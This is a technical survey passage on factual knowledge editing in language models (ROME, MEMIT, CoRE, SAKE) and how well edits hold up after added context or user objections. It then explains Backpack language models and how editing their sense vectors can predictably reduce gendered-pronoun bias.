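MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. With one key per fact in the columns of $K_1$, and the gap between each wanted and current value in the columns of $R$, the change to the matrix is

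$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is an estimate like $C$, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect what the layer already stores. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, editing six in GPT-J, one after another. The first edit closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what is left, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the keys for each layer because the earlier edits have changed them. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% after applying ROME 10,000 times in a row.

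### Where the preceding text comes in

By the time the model computes the key at "Cook", attention has already mixed in information from earlier words. The key therefore differs from text to text, while $k_*$ stays the same. For any key $k$, ROME's formula gives

$$W'k = Wk + \beta(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \beta(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit adds a fixed vector to the block's output, with a strength $\beta$ that depends on the text. The strength is 1 when the key equals $k_*$ and shrinks as the key becomes less similar. The formula also allows it to be negative. MEMIT adds one such vector for every edited fact, each with its own strength.

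To allow for this variation, ROME has the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, puts each one before the subject, and uses the average of the resulting keys as $k_*$. It also uses random texts in the search for $v_*$, and MEMIT does much the same. By the formula, the average of $\beta$ over the 50 texts is exactly 1, but $\beta$ could be 0.6 after one text and 1.4 after another. The averaging therefore fixes the edit's average strength over short, random openings, but not its strength after any single text. Long or closely related passages may also be quite unlike the sample.

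Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured how far keys move in Llama 2. They used the same kind of similarity as $\beta$, scaled so that the original key has a similarity of 1. After 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, the similarity fell to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rewording the subject, such as from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally lowered it to below 0.4.

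After long text, ROME's success fell less than these numbers would lead one to expect, from 100% to 89.8%, so many edits are evidently stronger than they need to be. With reworded subjects it fell to about 62%. Yan and colleagues also trained a small add-on that moves the keys for a subject back towards $k_*$. It raised ROME's success to 75.5% on rewordings that were not in its training data, but by only 1.5 points after long text.

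### How a single edit can wreck a model

Mixing up keys computed with and without preceding text can do far worse than weaken an edit. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) had found that one ROME edit was sometimes enough to make a model useless, with perplexity above 1,000. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced this to the standard ROME code. The code used the averaged key in most of the formula, but in one place in the denominator it used the key of the bare subject:

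$$(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}k^{u} \quad\text{instead of}\quad (C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}\bar k,$$

with $\bar k$ for the average and $k^u$ for the key without preceding text. Usually the two are similar and the slip does little harm. In the cases that collapsed, they were so different that the denominator came close to zero. In GPT-2 XL it averaged 0.04, compared with 9.60 for ordinary edits. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 9.60 makes the update 240 times as large, which is enough to swamp the block's output for many unrelated subjects.

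Nearly all the collapses in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J involved a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its activations look quite unlike those at later positions. Llama 2 mostly escapes because it puts a special token before every text, so the subject never comes first. (It has 21 collapse cases of its own among 21,919 facts, all with subjects ending in a full stop, which Yang and colleagues leave unexplained.)

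Using the averaged key throughout fixed the collapse. The highest perplexity of GPT-2 XL after one of the dangerous edits fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But the edits now mostly failed, because the test prompts still began with the bare subject:

| Model | New answer, bare prompt | New answer, random text first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% |
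| Llama 2 7B | 18.7% | 91.3% |

These cases are extreme, since ordinary edits succeed more than 90% of the time. But they are clear evidence that an edit's effect depends on the preceding text, because the weights are the same in both columns. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), which calls such edits "disabling edits", independently identified the same inconsistency and released corrected code.

### Text that brings back the old answer

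An edited fact is more likely to fail after related text than after unrelated text. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 2 7B and put various passages before the prompt. They first removed the old answer from the passages about the subject. The table shows how often the new and old answers appeared in the model's output.

| Text before the prompt | ROME: new | ROME: old | MEMIT: new | MEMIT: old |
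|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Wikipedia text about the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| The same, after a passage on another subject | 51.7% | 20.8% | 79.9% | 12.0% |
| Dialogue about the subject | 56.7% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 9.7% |

When Wikipedia text about the subject came first, at least 18% of ROME's outputs contained neither the new answer nor the original one, so a failed edit doesn't always restore the old fact. It is unclear why MEMIT's edits fail less often. Spreading the edit over several layers may help, but Ma and colleagues didn't test that.

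A weaker $\beta$ is one reason an edit can fail. Another is that ROME and MEMIT add a new value at the subject without removing information stored elsewhere in the model. If the text mentions the iPhone, the model can retrieve "Apple" at the word "iPhone", where the edit to "Tim Cook" has little or no effect. Attention can then carry "Apple" to the end of the prompt, so the model may still give the old answer even when the edit acts at full strength.

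Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, built a benchmark called CHED around such words. For each of 21,782 facts, they looked up entities that the Wikidata database links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. They took the ten rarest, since a word like "English" applies to too many people to identify any one of them, and kept the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer they were linked to. GPT-4o mini then used each one in a sentence of at most 20 words that leads into the prompt without naming the subject or either answer. For example, if the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one of the sentences is about FIBA, the international basketball federation. Another set of sentences names the subject or one of the answers.

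Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each method. An edit counted as a success only if the new answer appeared in the next 50 tokens and the old one did not. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are relatives of MEMIT, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. General ability is the average score on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Method | No added text | Sentence linked to old answer | Sentence naming old answer | General ability |
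|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 47.1 |
| PMET | 79.1% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 48.5 |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 56.0% | 35.9% | 45.9 |
| FT-M | 73.7% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 16.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 90.5% | 78.0% | 7.4 |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 47.6 |

Among the methods that left the model's general ability mostly intact, one short sentence linked to the old answer lowered scores by 9 to 22 points. EMMET looks more robust than these methods, but it ruined the model's general ability.

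The strict scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat. After one edit, a model output that people in Colombia understand English, then generated advice to learn some basic Spanish. The scoring counts this as a failure, though the two statements are compatible. In a separate test that checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after sentences linked to the old answer and 92.4% of the time after random sentences, so the content of the sentences matters. When the sentences came from the user in a chat format, the figures were 73.9% and 87.4%.

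Scoring can also make an edit look more successful than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that ROME's success rate on single edits to Llama 2 7B fell from 99.6% under the usual test to 83.6% under a more realistic one.

CoRE, the last row of the table, is Park and colleagues' own method. It keeps MEMIT's weight update but changes the search for the new value in two ways. MEMIT's random texts start with common words such as "The" or "Because" and hardly disturb the fact. CoRE replaces them with 15 sentences about the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also adds a penalty,

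$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i^\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ after the $i$-th text, $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, and $D$ is the number of entries in an activation. The inner sum is proportional to the variance of the activations across the texts. The penalty therefore favours a value whose consequences depend less on what came before.

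CoRE reduces the loss from sentences linked to the old answer from 18 points to 9. On Llama 3, the better choice of texts accounts for 7.4 points of CoRE's 10.4-point gain over MEMIT on these sentences. On Mistral 7B, the penalty contributes more than the choice of texts. CoRE still loses 37 points on Llama 3 after sentences that name the old answer. Lower variance across 15 sample texts also doesn't guarantee that the edit will work after other texts.

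### Prompts that cast doubt on the edit

A user can also object to the new answer directly. When Ma and colleagues tested this, ROME's success fell to 16.9% and MEMIT's to 24.2%. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, reused the two kinds of objection. One repeats the new answer, says it can't be right and asks the model to think again. The other also names the old answer and includes an apology for the confusion. (A newer steering-based editor, in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), faces the same two prompts.)

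SAKE changes the final activation while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. To prepare an edit, it collects activations for about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, once as they are and once with an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. It then fits a map $h' = Ah + b$ that gives the first set of activations the mean and covariance of the second. At run time, it applies the map only if a prompt's representation lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the centre of the paraphrases. The table shows how often the model kept to the new answer across 150 edits.

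| Method | GPT-2 XL: objection | GPT-2 XL: old answer named | Llama 2 7B: objection | Llama 2 7B: old answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 23.3% |
| New fact stated in the prompt | 4.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Added steering vector | 82.0% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 98.0% |
| SAKE | 98.7% | 98.7% | 92.0% | 98.7% |

SAKE's timing probably explains much of this. ROME changes the activation at the subject, and the objection can outweigh that change in the many layers that follow. SAKE acts after the last layer, when the model has finished processing the objection. The simple steering vector, which uses the same distance test to decide when to act, also did well, so the fitted map can't account for all of SAKE's success.

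SAKE's effect on the next token can be computed from only the unedited run's final activation and the result of the distance test. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simpler edit of this kind, which raises only the logit of the wanted token. When its test finds no matching fact, the model's output does not change.

An editor that acts only on relevant prompts depends on how well it identifies them. Ma and colleagues tested one called SERAC, which uses a trained classifier to decide when to act. It gave the new answer to 97.9% of simple paraphrases but only 1.4% of fill-in-the-blank versions of the same prompts, because the classifier failed to recognise them.

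### Facts that depend on the text they came with

Added text can also help a model recall an edited fact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on whole passages instead of single facts, then asked about each fact separately. The models were much worse at recalling facts from later in a passage, and one measure of overlap with the correct answer fell by up to 56%. Putting the earlier part of the passage before the question almost restored the probability of the correct answer, even though that part didn't contain the answer.

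An edited fact can fail after other text because the edit trains the model to predict each word from everything before it. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a simplified Transformer in which two earlier tokens get almost all the attention, one relevant to the fact and one incidental. After one training step, the model gives the new answer if both tokens are present. If the incidental token is missing, an old association with the relevant token determines the answer. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) adds that earlier text makes later words easier to predict, so the training loss understates how much the model still has to learn.

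Obvious remedies didn't work well. Training on separate sentences left pronouns with nothing to refer to, and paraphrasing the passage made recall worse throughout. Zhou and colleagues instead penalise the model when its predictions from the full passage differ from its predictions from only the last few tokens. This reduced the dependence on earlier text by 45%. Like CoRE, their method trains the model to respond similarly in different contexts but doesn't guarantee that it will.

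### Edits that reach the wrong subject

An edit can also affect another subject whose key is too similar to $k_*$. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for such keys. The closest match for "Michael Jordan" was the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists, so an edit to Jordan's sport could change Kobe Bryant's as well. In Park and colleagues' tests, the score for leaving other facts unchanged fell from 48.1 to 34.7 after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.

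This limits what a stronger edit can achieve. A larger $v_* - Wk_*$ compensates for a low $\beta$ after unusual text, but it also strengthens the effect on every similar subject. If some text makes Jordan's key less similar to $k_*$ than Kobe's is, no single strength is likely to be right for both. SAKE has the same problem with $\varepsilon$. With SAKE, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 82% of paraphrases, compared with 68% with ROME, but it preserved only 86% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 93% with ROME.

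### When the model should follow the text

Sometimes the old answer is correct despite the edit. If a prompt quotes an old article that says Tim Cook works for Apple and asks where he works according to the article, the model should say "Apple". A test that counts every old answer as a failure would mark this correct answer wrong.

CHED mostly avoids the problem when its sentences only hint at the old answer, since mentioning FIBA is no reason to change Jordan's sport. Success is harder to interpret when the text names the new answer. Even the unedited Llama 3 gave the new answer 40% of the time after such sentences, presumably by picking it up from the text. Results from the doubt prompts are even harder to interpret because the edits are deliberately false, so the user who objects is right. A real correction would normally be true, and ideally the model would stand by it against a bare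 objection but give way to good evidence. The doubt prompts don't test how the model responds to good evidence.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) separates these cases by varying the evidence. For each question, the model reads a passage that supports its remembered answer, presents a different answer as a genuine update, falsely asserts that different answer, or backs it with an unsupported claim of authority. The paper measures the log-probability of the different answer minus that of the remembered one. A model that can tell good evidence from bad should switch to the different answer after the genuine update but not after the false claims.

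Anand used this measure to study 174 unedited facts in Qwen2.5-7B before and after 1,000 MEMIT edits to other facts. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%. But on the false claims, the measure varied 38% less from fact to fact, so the model distinguished less between them. Random weight changes of a similar size reduced the variation by only 2%.

Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% in a stress test where every question came with three documents: one correct, one outdated and one misleading. The measure correctly ranked the edited models by how badly they would do, but its predictions of which facts a MEMIT-edited model would get wrong were barely better than chance.

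## Fixed word vectors with weights that depend on context

In a Transformer, an edit to the embedding of "CEO" is specific to that word, but its effect is hard to predict. A later edit has a more predictable effect but is no longer specific to the word. The Backpack allows edits that are both late and specific to one word. Its Transformer processes the prefix and outputs only a set of weights. The model then computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors belonging to the words in the prefix, and the logits depend only on that sum.

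### How a Backpack makes a prediction

A Backpack has $k$ vectors for every token $x$ in its vocabulary, $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, called sense vectors. They are the same in every text. Hewitt and colleagues use 16 per token in most of their models. To predict what follows position $i$, the model computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad z_w = e_w\cdot o_i .$$

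The number $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is the contextualization weight on sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$, and $e_w$ is the embedding of the candidate next token $w$. A softmax turns the logits $z_w$ into probabilities. No feed-forward block or normalisation comes between the sum and the logits.

The weights come from an ordinary Transformer followed by one more attention step. The Transformer produces an activation $h_j$ at every position, and each sense has its own query and key matrices, $Q_\ell$ and $K_\ell$:

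$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \frac{e^{\,Q_\ell h_i\cdot K_\ell h_j}}{\sum_{r\le i} e^{\,Q_\ell h_i\cdot K_\ell h_r}} .$$

The weights are therefore never negative, and for each sense they sum to one over the prefix. After "The CEO believes that", the four words might have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for one sense and quite different weights for another. The activations $h_j$ affect the prediction only through these numbers. (The name is a play on "bag of words", a kind of model that ignores word order. A backpack is a more orderly bag.)

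A feed-forward network computes each token's sense vectors from the token's embedding, $C(x) = \mathrm{FF}(e_x)$. Its input is a single token, so its output can't depend on context, and after training all the sense vectors can be computed once and stored in a table. Training the table directly would be wasteful, because for the largest model it would have 50,257 tokens × 16 senses × 768 entries, or about 618 million parameters.

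### Two older models of the same form

The simplest Backpack has one sense per word and gives every word the same weight. The continuous bag-of-words version of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, is an example. It predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the $n$ surrounding words, so each weight is $1/n$. Hewitt adapts it to predict the last word of a sequence from the average of the earlier words' vectors, which makes it a very simple language model.

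In such a model, adding a vector to the entry for "CEO" has the same effect on the logits in every text of a given length that contains the word once. In a Transformer, the effect varies far more. But the simpler model ignores word order, so it gives the same prediction after "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In a Backpack, the weights depend on the whole prefix, including word order, so the size of the effect is no longer constant.

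A single layer of attention also adds up fixed word vectors with weights that depend on context. In the first layer, a head multiplies each token's embedding by a fixed matrix $M_\ell$ and adds up the results using its attention weights, so $M_\ell e_x$ is a sense vector for the token $x$ (leaving aside position information and normalisation). In the second layer, the head multiplies an activation that already includes information from other words, so the result is no longer a fixed vector for one token. A stack of pure attention layers could still be written as a Backpack by counting every path through the heads and skip connections as a separate sense, but 12 layers of 12 heads would need $13^{12}$ senses, about 23 trillion.

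Feed-forward blocks prevent a Transformer's output from being written as a weighted sum of fixed word vectors, even if the weights depend on context. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a trained Transformer's output by applying its heads' matrices directly to the word embeddings, and the relative error was 0.85. Most of what a Transformer computes evidently doesn't fit the Backpack's form, so a Backpack has to learn to predict text in a different way.

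### What an edit to a sense vector does

Suppose somebody adds a vector $d$ to sense $m$ of "CEO" and changes nothing else. The Transformer that computes the weights doesn't use the sense vectors, so all the weights stay exactly as they were. If $J$ is the set of positions where "CEO" occurs in the prefix $x$, the sum changes by

$$o_i' - o_i = \sum_{j\in J}\alpha_{mij}\, d,$$

and the logit of any token $w$ therefore changes by

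$$\Delta_w(x) = a(x)\,(e_w\cdot d), \qquad a(x) = \sum_{j\in J}\alpha_{mij} .$$

The factor $e_w\cdot d$ is the same after every prefix. Only $a(x)$, the total weight on the edited sense, depends on the text, and it is always between 0 and 1. The edit therefore never raises a word's logit after one prefix and lowers it after another, and it never changes that logit by more than $|e_w\cdot d|$. The change can be computed from the unedited run, which already contains the weights.

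The same holds for the gap between the logits of "he" and "she", which changes by $a(x)\,(e_{\text{he}} - e_{\text{she}})\cdot d$. The sign of this change can't vary here, because the same $a(x)$ multiplies both logits.

For an example with invented numbers, take an edit to "CEO" with $e_{\text{he}}\cdot d = -3$ and $e_{\text{she}}\cdot d = +1$. At full weight it would shift the gap by −4. Suppose the edited sense has a weight of 0.5 after one prefix and 0.1 after another:

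| Prefix | Weight | Change in "he" | Change in "she" | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The CEO believes that" | 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "After the merger, the CEO said that" | 0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The effect is five times as large after the first prefix as after the second, but the bias shrinks in both cases. The odds for "he" fall from 55:1 to 7.4:1 after the first prefix and from 2.7:1 to 1.8:1 after the second. If "CEO" occurred twice in one text, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the weights would add up to 0.6 and the gap would change by −2.4.

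The guarantee doesn't ensure that the edit is the right size. Doubling $d$ would close the gap after the first prefix but leave a gap of 0.2 after the second. After a prefix with a gap of 1.0 and a weight of 0.5, the doubled edit would overshoot, changing the gap to −3.0, a strong preference for "she". An editor can calculate these effects in advance but can't find one $d$ that suits every text.

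Editing a Backpack's sense vectors can't change the weights, so a Backpack lacks the key route that made the edit backfire in the "actress" example. Its sums behave like the calculations that hold attention fixed around one prompt, but without the need to freeze anything. Sun and Hewitt (2023) explain in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that the word alone determines what a sense means for the prediction, and the context determines only how important it is. Hewitt compares the senses to knobs that can be turned up or down with reliable effects.

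The formula is simple algebra, so experiments can only check that the code implements it correctly. Skianis and colleagues ran this check on a Backpack they had trained. They removed the ten largest contributions to a logit, one at a time, at each of 300 positions, and compared the predicted changes in the logit with the actual changes. The typical error was about one part in a million. They also found no negative weights in the model that Hewitt and colleagues had released.

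If an editor adds $d_1$ to one sense of "CEO" and $d_2$ to another, the logit of $w$ changes by $a_1(x)\,(e_w\cdot d_1) + a_2(x)\,(e_w\cdot d_2)$. This change is still computable, but if one edit raises the logit and the other lowers it, the sign of the total change depends on the relative weights of the two senses after that prefix.

### Where the guarantee ends

The formula doesn't explain why the weight is 0.5 after one prefix and 0.1 after another. In the largest model of Hewitt and colleagues, a Transformer with 124 million parameters computes the weights, which are as hard to explain as anything else a Transformer computes. An edit inside that Transformer has effects as unpredictable as in any other. A Backpack still depends on context, but for any one sense of any one word, context changes only a single number, the weight.

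The weights can also carry part of the bias. The model's Transformer has already processed "CEO" when it sets the weights on "believes" and "that", so it can make "he" more likely by giving more weight to a sense of "that" which favours "he". Setting all 16 sense vectors of "CEO" to zero would not remove this part of the bias. The edit also doesn't reduce the bias after "chief executive", whose tokens have their own sense vectors.

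The guarantee covers logits, and probabilities can move the other way. Suppose an edit raises the logit of "he" by 0.5 and that of "they" by 1.5 after two different prefixes, and leaves the other logits alone:

| "he" before | "they" before | All other tokens before | "he" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 49% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

The logits change by the same amounts in both cases, but after the second prefix the probability of "they" rises so much that "he" becomes less likely. Probability ratios are safer to compare, because the odds of "he" against "they" fall by the same factor both times.

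During text generation, the formula still applies to each prefix separately. But each new token helps determine the next set of weights and adds its own sense vectors to the sum, so the formula can't predict how the edited and unedited texts will differ once they contain different words.

The effect of an edit also depends on which stored numbers one changes. Hewitt and colleagues' model uses the same embedding matrix as input to the Transformer, as input to the network that computes the sense vectors, and in the output step. Editing the embedding of "CEO" would therefore change all of the word's sense vectors, the weights in any text that contains it, and its logit after every text. Editing the feed-forward network that produces the sense vectors would not change the weights, but it would change the sense vectors of other words. To keep the guarantee and affect only one word, the editor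 has to change that word's sense vectors after the network has computed them.

### How well a Backpack predicts text

All this is of little use unless a weighted sum of fixed vectors predicts text well. Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, for about 52 billion tokens, or five passes through the data. For comparison, they trained ordinary Transformers identical to the ones inside the Backpacks.

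The table reports perplexity on OpenWebText and Wikipedia text, and results on two tests, LAMBADA and BLiMP. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which requires information from well before the final sentence. BLiMP uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one.

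| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

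At the largest size, the two models are equally good on OpenWebText, and the Backpack is better on LAMBADA. But it needs 46 million more parameters, nearly all of them for the sense vectors, and takes about 1.4 times as long to run. It also needed longer to converge in training. (Later comparisons at equal parameter counts are less kind to it.)

The trend across sizes is less encouraging than the last two rows. The Backpack's lead on OpenWebText shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0 and then 0.1. Its deficit on BLiMP grows from 2.2 points to 5.6, because the Transformer improves with size and the Backpack hardly does. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain the grammar results. The largest models were each trained only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance, but the steadily growing gap on BLiMP probably isn't.

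The number of senses matters a lot. In a shorter training run with a mid-sized model, Hewitt and colleagues varied only $k$:

| Senses per token | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.1 |

Going from one sense to four adds less than 2% to the model's size, so size can't explain the improvement. With one sense, the model can vary how much each word contributes but not which aspect of the word it uses. The last step, from 16 senses to 64, adds nearly 20 million parameters, so some of that gain may come from the model's larger size.

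### Whether a weighted sum is expressive enough

Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers. They report a common objection that adding up fixed vectors shouldn't be able to handle negation. After "The food was not good", the vectors for "good" are the same as without "not", and a non-negative weight can't reverse them. They reply that the Transformer has processed "not" when it computes the weights, so it can shift weight from the pleasant senses of "good" to other senses in the prefix. This works only if the prefix contains suitable senses.

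They also argue that if the available sense vectors include as many linearly independent ones as the output has dimensions, an expressive enough network could combine them to produce any output. In their largest model this takes at least 48 tokens, since each token supplies 16 vectors and the output has 768 dimensions.

This argument is too generous, because building an arbitrary output generally requires negative weights as well. Skianis and colleagues prove that the contribution of each sense always lies within the region spanned by that sense's vectors in the prefix. With two tokens, for example, it must lie on the line segment between their two vectors. With a single token there is no freedom at all, and the output is the plain sum of that token's senses. (Allowing negative weights is one of the changes that later work has tried.)

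The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about cases where word meanings interact nonlinearly. The limits are clearest when a weighted sum has to replace the final activations of an existing Transformer. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) reports that it takes 287 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in these activations in the small model SmolLM2-360M, so a converted Backpack with only a few senses has to compress much of what the original model uses. A model trained as a Backpack from the start doesn't have to match another model's activations, and the results on OpenWebText suggest that it learns other ways to predict text.

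Hewitt and colleagues also call it fundamentally uncertain whether the design scales. Three years later, this is still largely untested. The Backpacks that Skianis and colleagues trained have at most 350 million parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a much larger interpretable model of a different kind and still lists Backpacks among the small-scale designs.

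### What the sense vectors encode

Nothing in the training tells a Backpack what each sense should stand for. To find out what it has learned, one multiplies a sense vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are exactly what the sense adds to the logits, up to its weight. The highest-scoring tokens for a few senses of the 170M model look like this:

| Sense | Apparent role | Examples |
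|---|---|---|
| 3 | What comes next | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, groups |
| 7 | Associations of names | "Apple": macOS, iCloud, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | Related words | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "quickly": quick, fast |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | "build": bridges, wall, rapport; "appreciate": nuance, beauty, irony |

Sense vectors with the same number tend to have similar roles across many words, probably because one shared network computes them all. These roles have little to do with dictionary senses. For example, one sense vector for "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another promotes "replication" and "citation", and a third promotes "settled".

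The lists can mislead because they show only the highest-scoring words in the vocabulary. Sense 10 of "nurse" gives "She" a score of +11.6 and "himself" a score of −13.4. For "developer", the same sense's largest scores in magnitude are negative, at −15.3 for "She" and −15.1 for "herself", so a list of the highest-scoring words would omit them. A sense can lower a logit as well as raise it, even though the weights are never negative.

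Word similarity tests provide less selective evidence. They compare how a model's vectors rank pairs of words with how people rated the same pairs for similarity or relatedness. The table gives rank correlations on three sets of ratings. The "least similar sense" row uses the lowest similarity between two words across all 16 senses, so a pair scores highly only if the words are alike in every sense.

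| Vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | WordSim-353 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, least similar sense | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.607 |
| Transformer (124M) embeddings | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J (6B) embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.673 |
| Best specialised single-vector method | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.764 |

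Sense 14 is the best at judging verbs, which fits its apparent link to the objects of verbs. The Backpack beats the embeddings of GPT-J, a model 35 times its size, on all three test sets. This comparison somewhat favors the Backpack, because GPT-J does most of its processing in later layers and doesn't depend much on rich embeddings. Skianis and colleagues repeated the tests on the released model and found the same pattern, with slightly higher correlations.

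The guarantee doesn't require the senses to be interpretable, because the formula for $\Delta_w(x)$ also holds for a sense vector of random numbers. But the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the senses happen to specialise. An editor who wants to remove a bias and keep everything else needs the bias to be concentrated in a sense that has few other effects. Hewitt and colleagues say that no architecture, including the Backpack, is inherently interpretable.

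### Characters instead of words

The Backpack suits English because most common English words are single tokens. Hewitt and colleagues warned that the method might work less well in languages where tokens and words match less closely. Sun and Hewitt tested this with a Chinese model whose tokens are single characters. Many Chinese words combine several characters, and the meaning of the word isn't always clear from the characters in it.

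The larger Backpack, with 134 million parameters and 16 senses per character, reached a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a Transformer with 104 million parameters. At a smaller size, the Backpack was slightly better, with 16.25 against 16.66. Its training was harder to keep stable because, without normalisation after the weighted sum, a batch of low-quality text could change the sense vectors drastically. Normalising the sum would probably help, but each sense's effect on the logits would then depend on all the other senses, so the guarantee would be lost.

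The senses again specialise. Sense 10 promotes characters that complete words, such as those that turn 进 ("enter") into the words for "march", "attack" and "make progress". Sense 12 captures related meanings, such as "early", "night" and "wake up" for 天 ("sky" or "day"). On two word-similarity tests, averaged character senses achieved correlations of 0.38 and 0.43, better than the 0.23 and 0.33 for averaged Transformer embeddings. Vectors trained directly on whole words did far better than both, at about 0.6.

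A character means different things in different words, so Sun and Hewitt also looked at how the model combines characters. For each sense, they measured how a word's total weight divides among its characters in a range of short prompts. The shares stayed within 20% of their average in about 96% of cases for compound words, 90% for loanwords and 99% for idioms. A Chinese word therefore has something like its own sense vectors, which mix those of its characters in nearly constant proportions, though the total weight on the word can still vary with the context. But the guarantee applies to characters, so editing 兵 ("arms") to change the word for "soldier", 士兵, affects every other word that contains 兵.

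The clearest case where exact contributions don't explain a prediction is one of the idioms, 画蛇添足 ("drawing legs on a snake"), which means spoiling something by adding to it. Given the first three characters, the model correctly predicted the fourth. Yet no single sense predicted it, and none of the 16 gave it an unusually high or low score. Three characters with 16 senses each make 48 contributions. If each raised the right character's score by only 0.1 more than its closest rival's, the total difference would be 4.8, or odds of about 120 to 1, and no contribution would stand out. One could still calculate exactly what removing any of them would do, but no particular sense would be the reason for the prediction.

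## Editing a Backpack's word vectors

No single sense was responsible for the Chinese idiom, so there would have been no obvious sense to edit. Gender stereotypes about professions are more concentrated. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words in their 170M Backpack raises the probability of the stereotypical pronoun. They tried to remove the stereotype by editing that sense, then used other edits to change the topic of generated text and the company that the model associates with a product.

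### Turning down a gendered sense

The edit multiplies sense 10 of a profession word by a number $\lambda$ below 1. This is the same as adding $d = -(1-\lambda)\,C_{10}$ to the sense vector $C_{10}$, so the guarantee for edits to a single sense applies. The gap between "he" and "she" changes by

$$-(1-\lambda)\,a(x)\,(e_{\text{he}}-e_{\text{she}})\cdot C_{10},$$

where $a(x)$ is again the weight on the edited sense after the prefix $x$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the sense completely.

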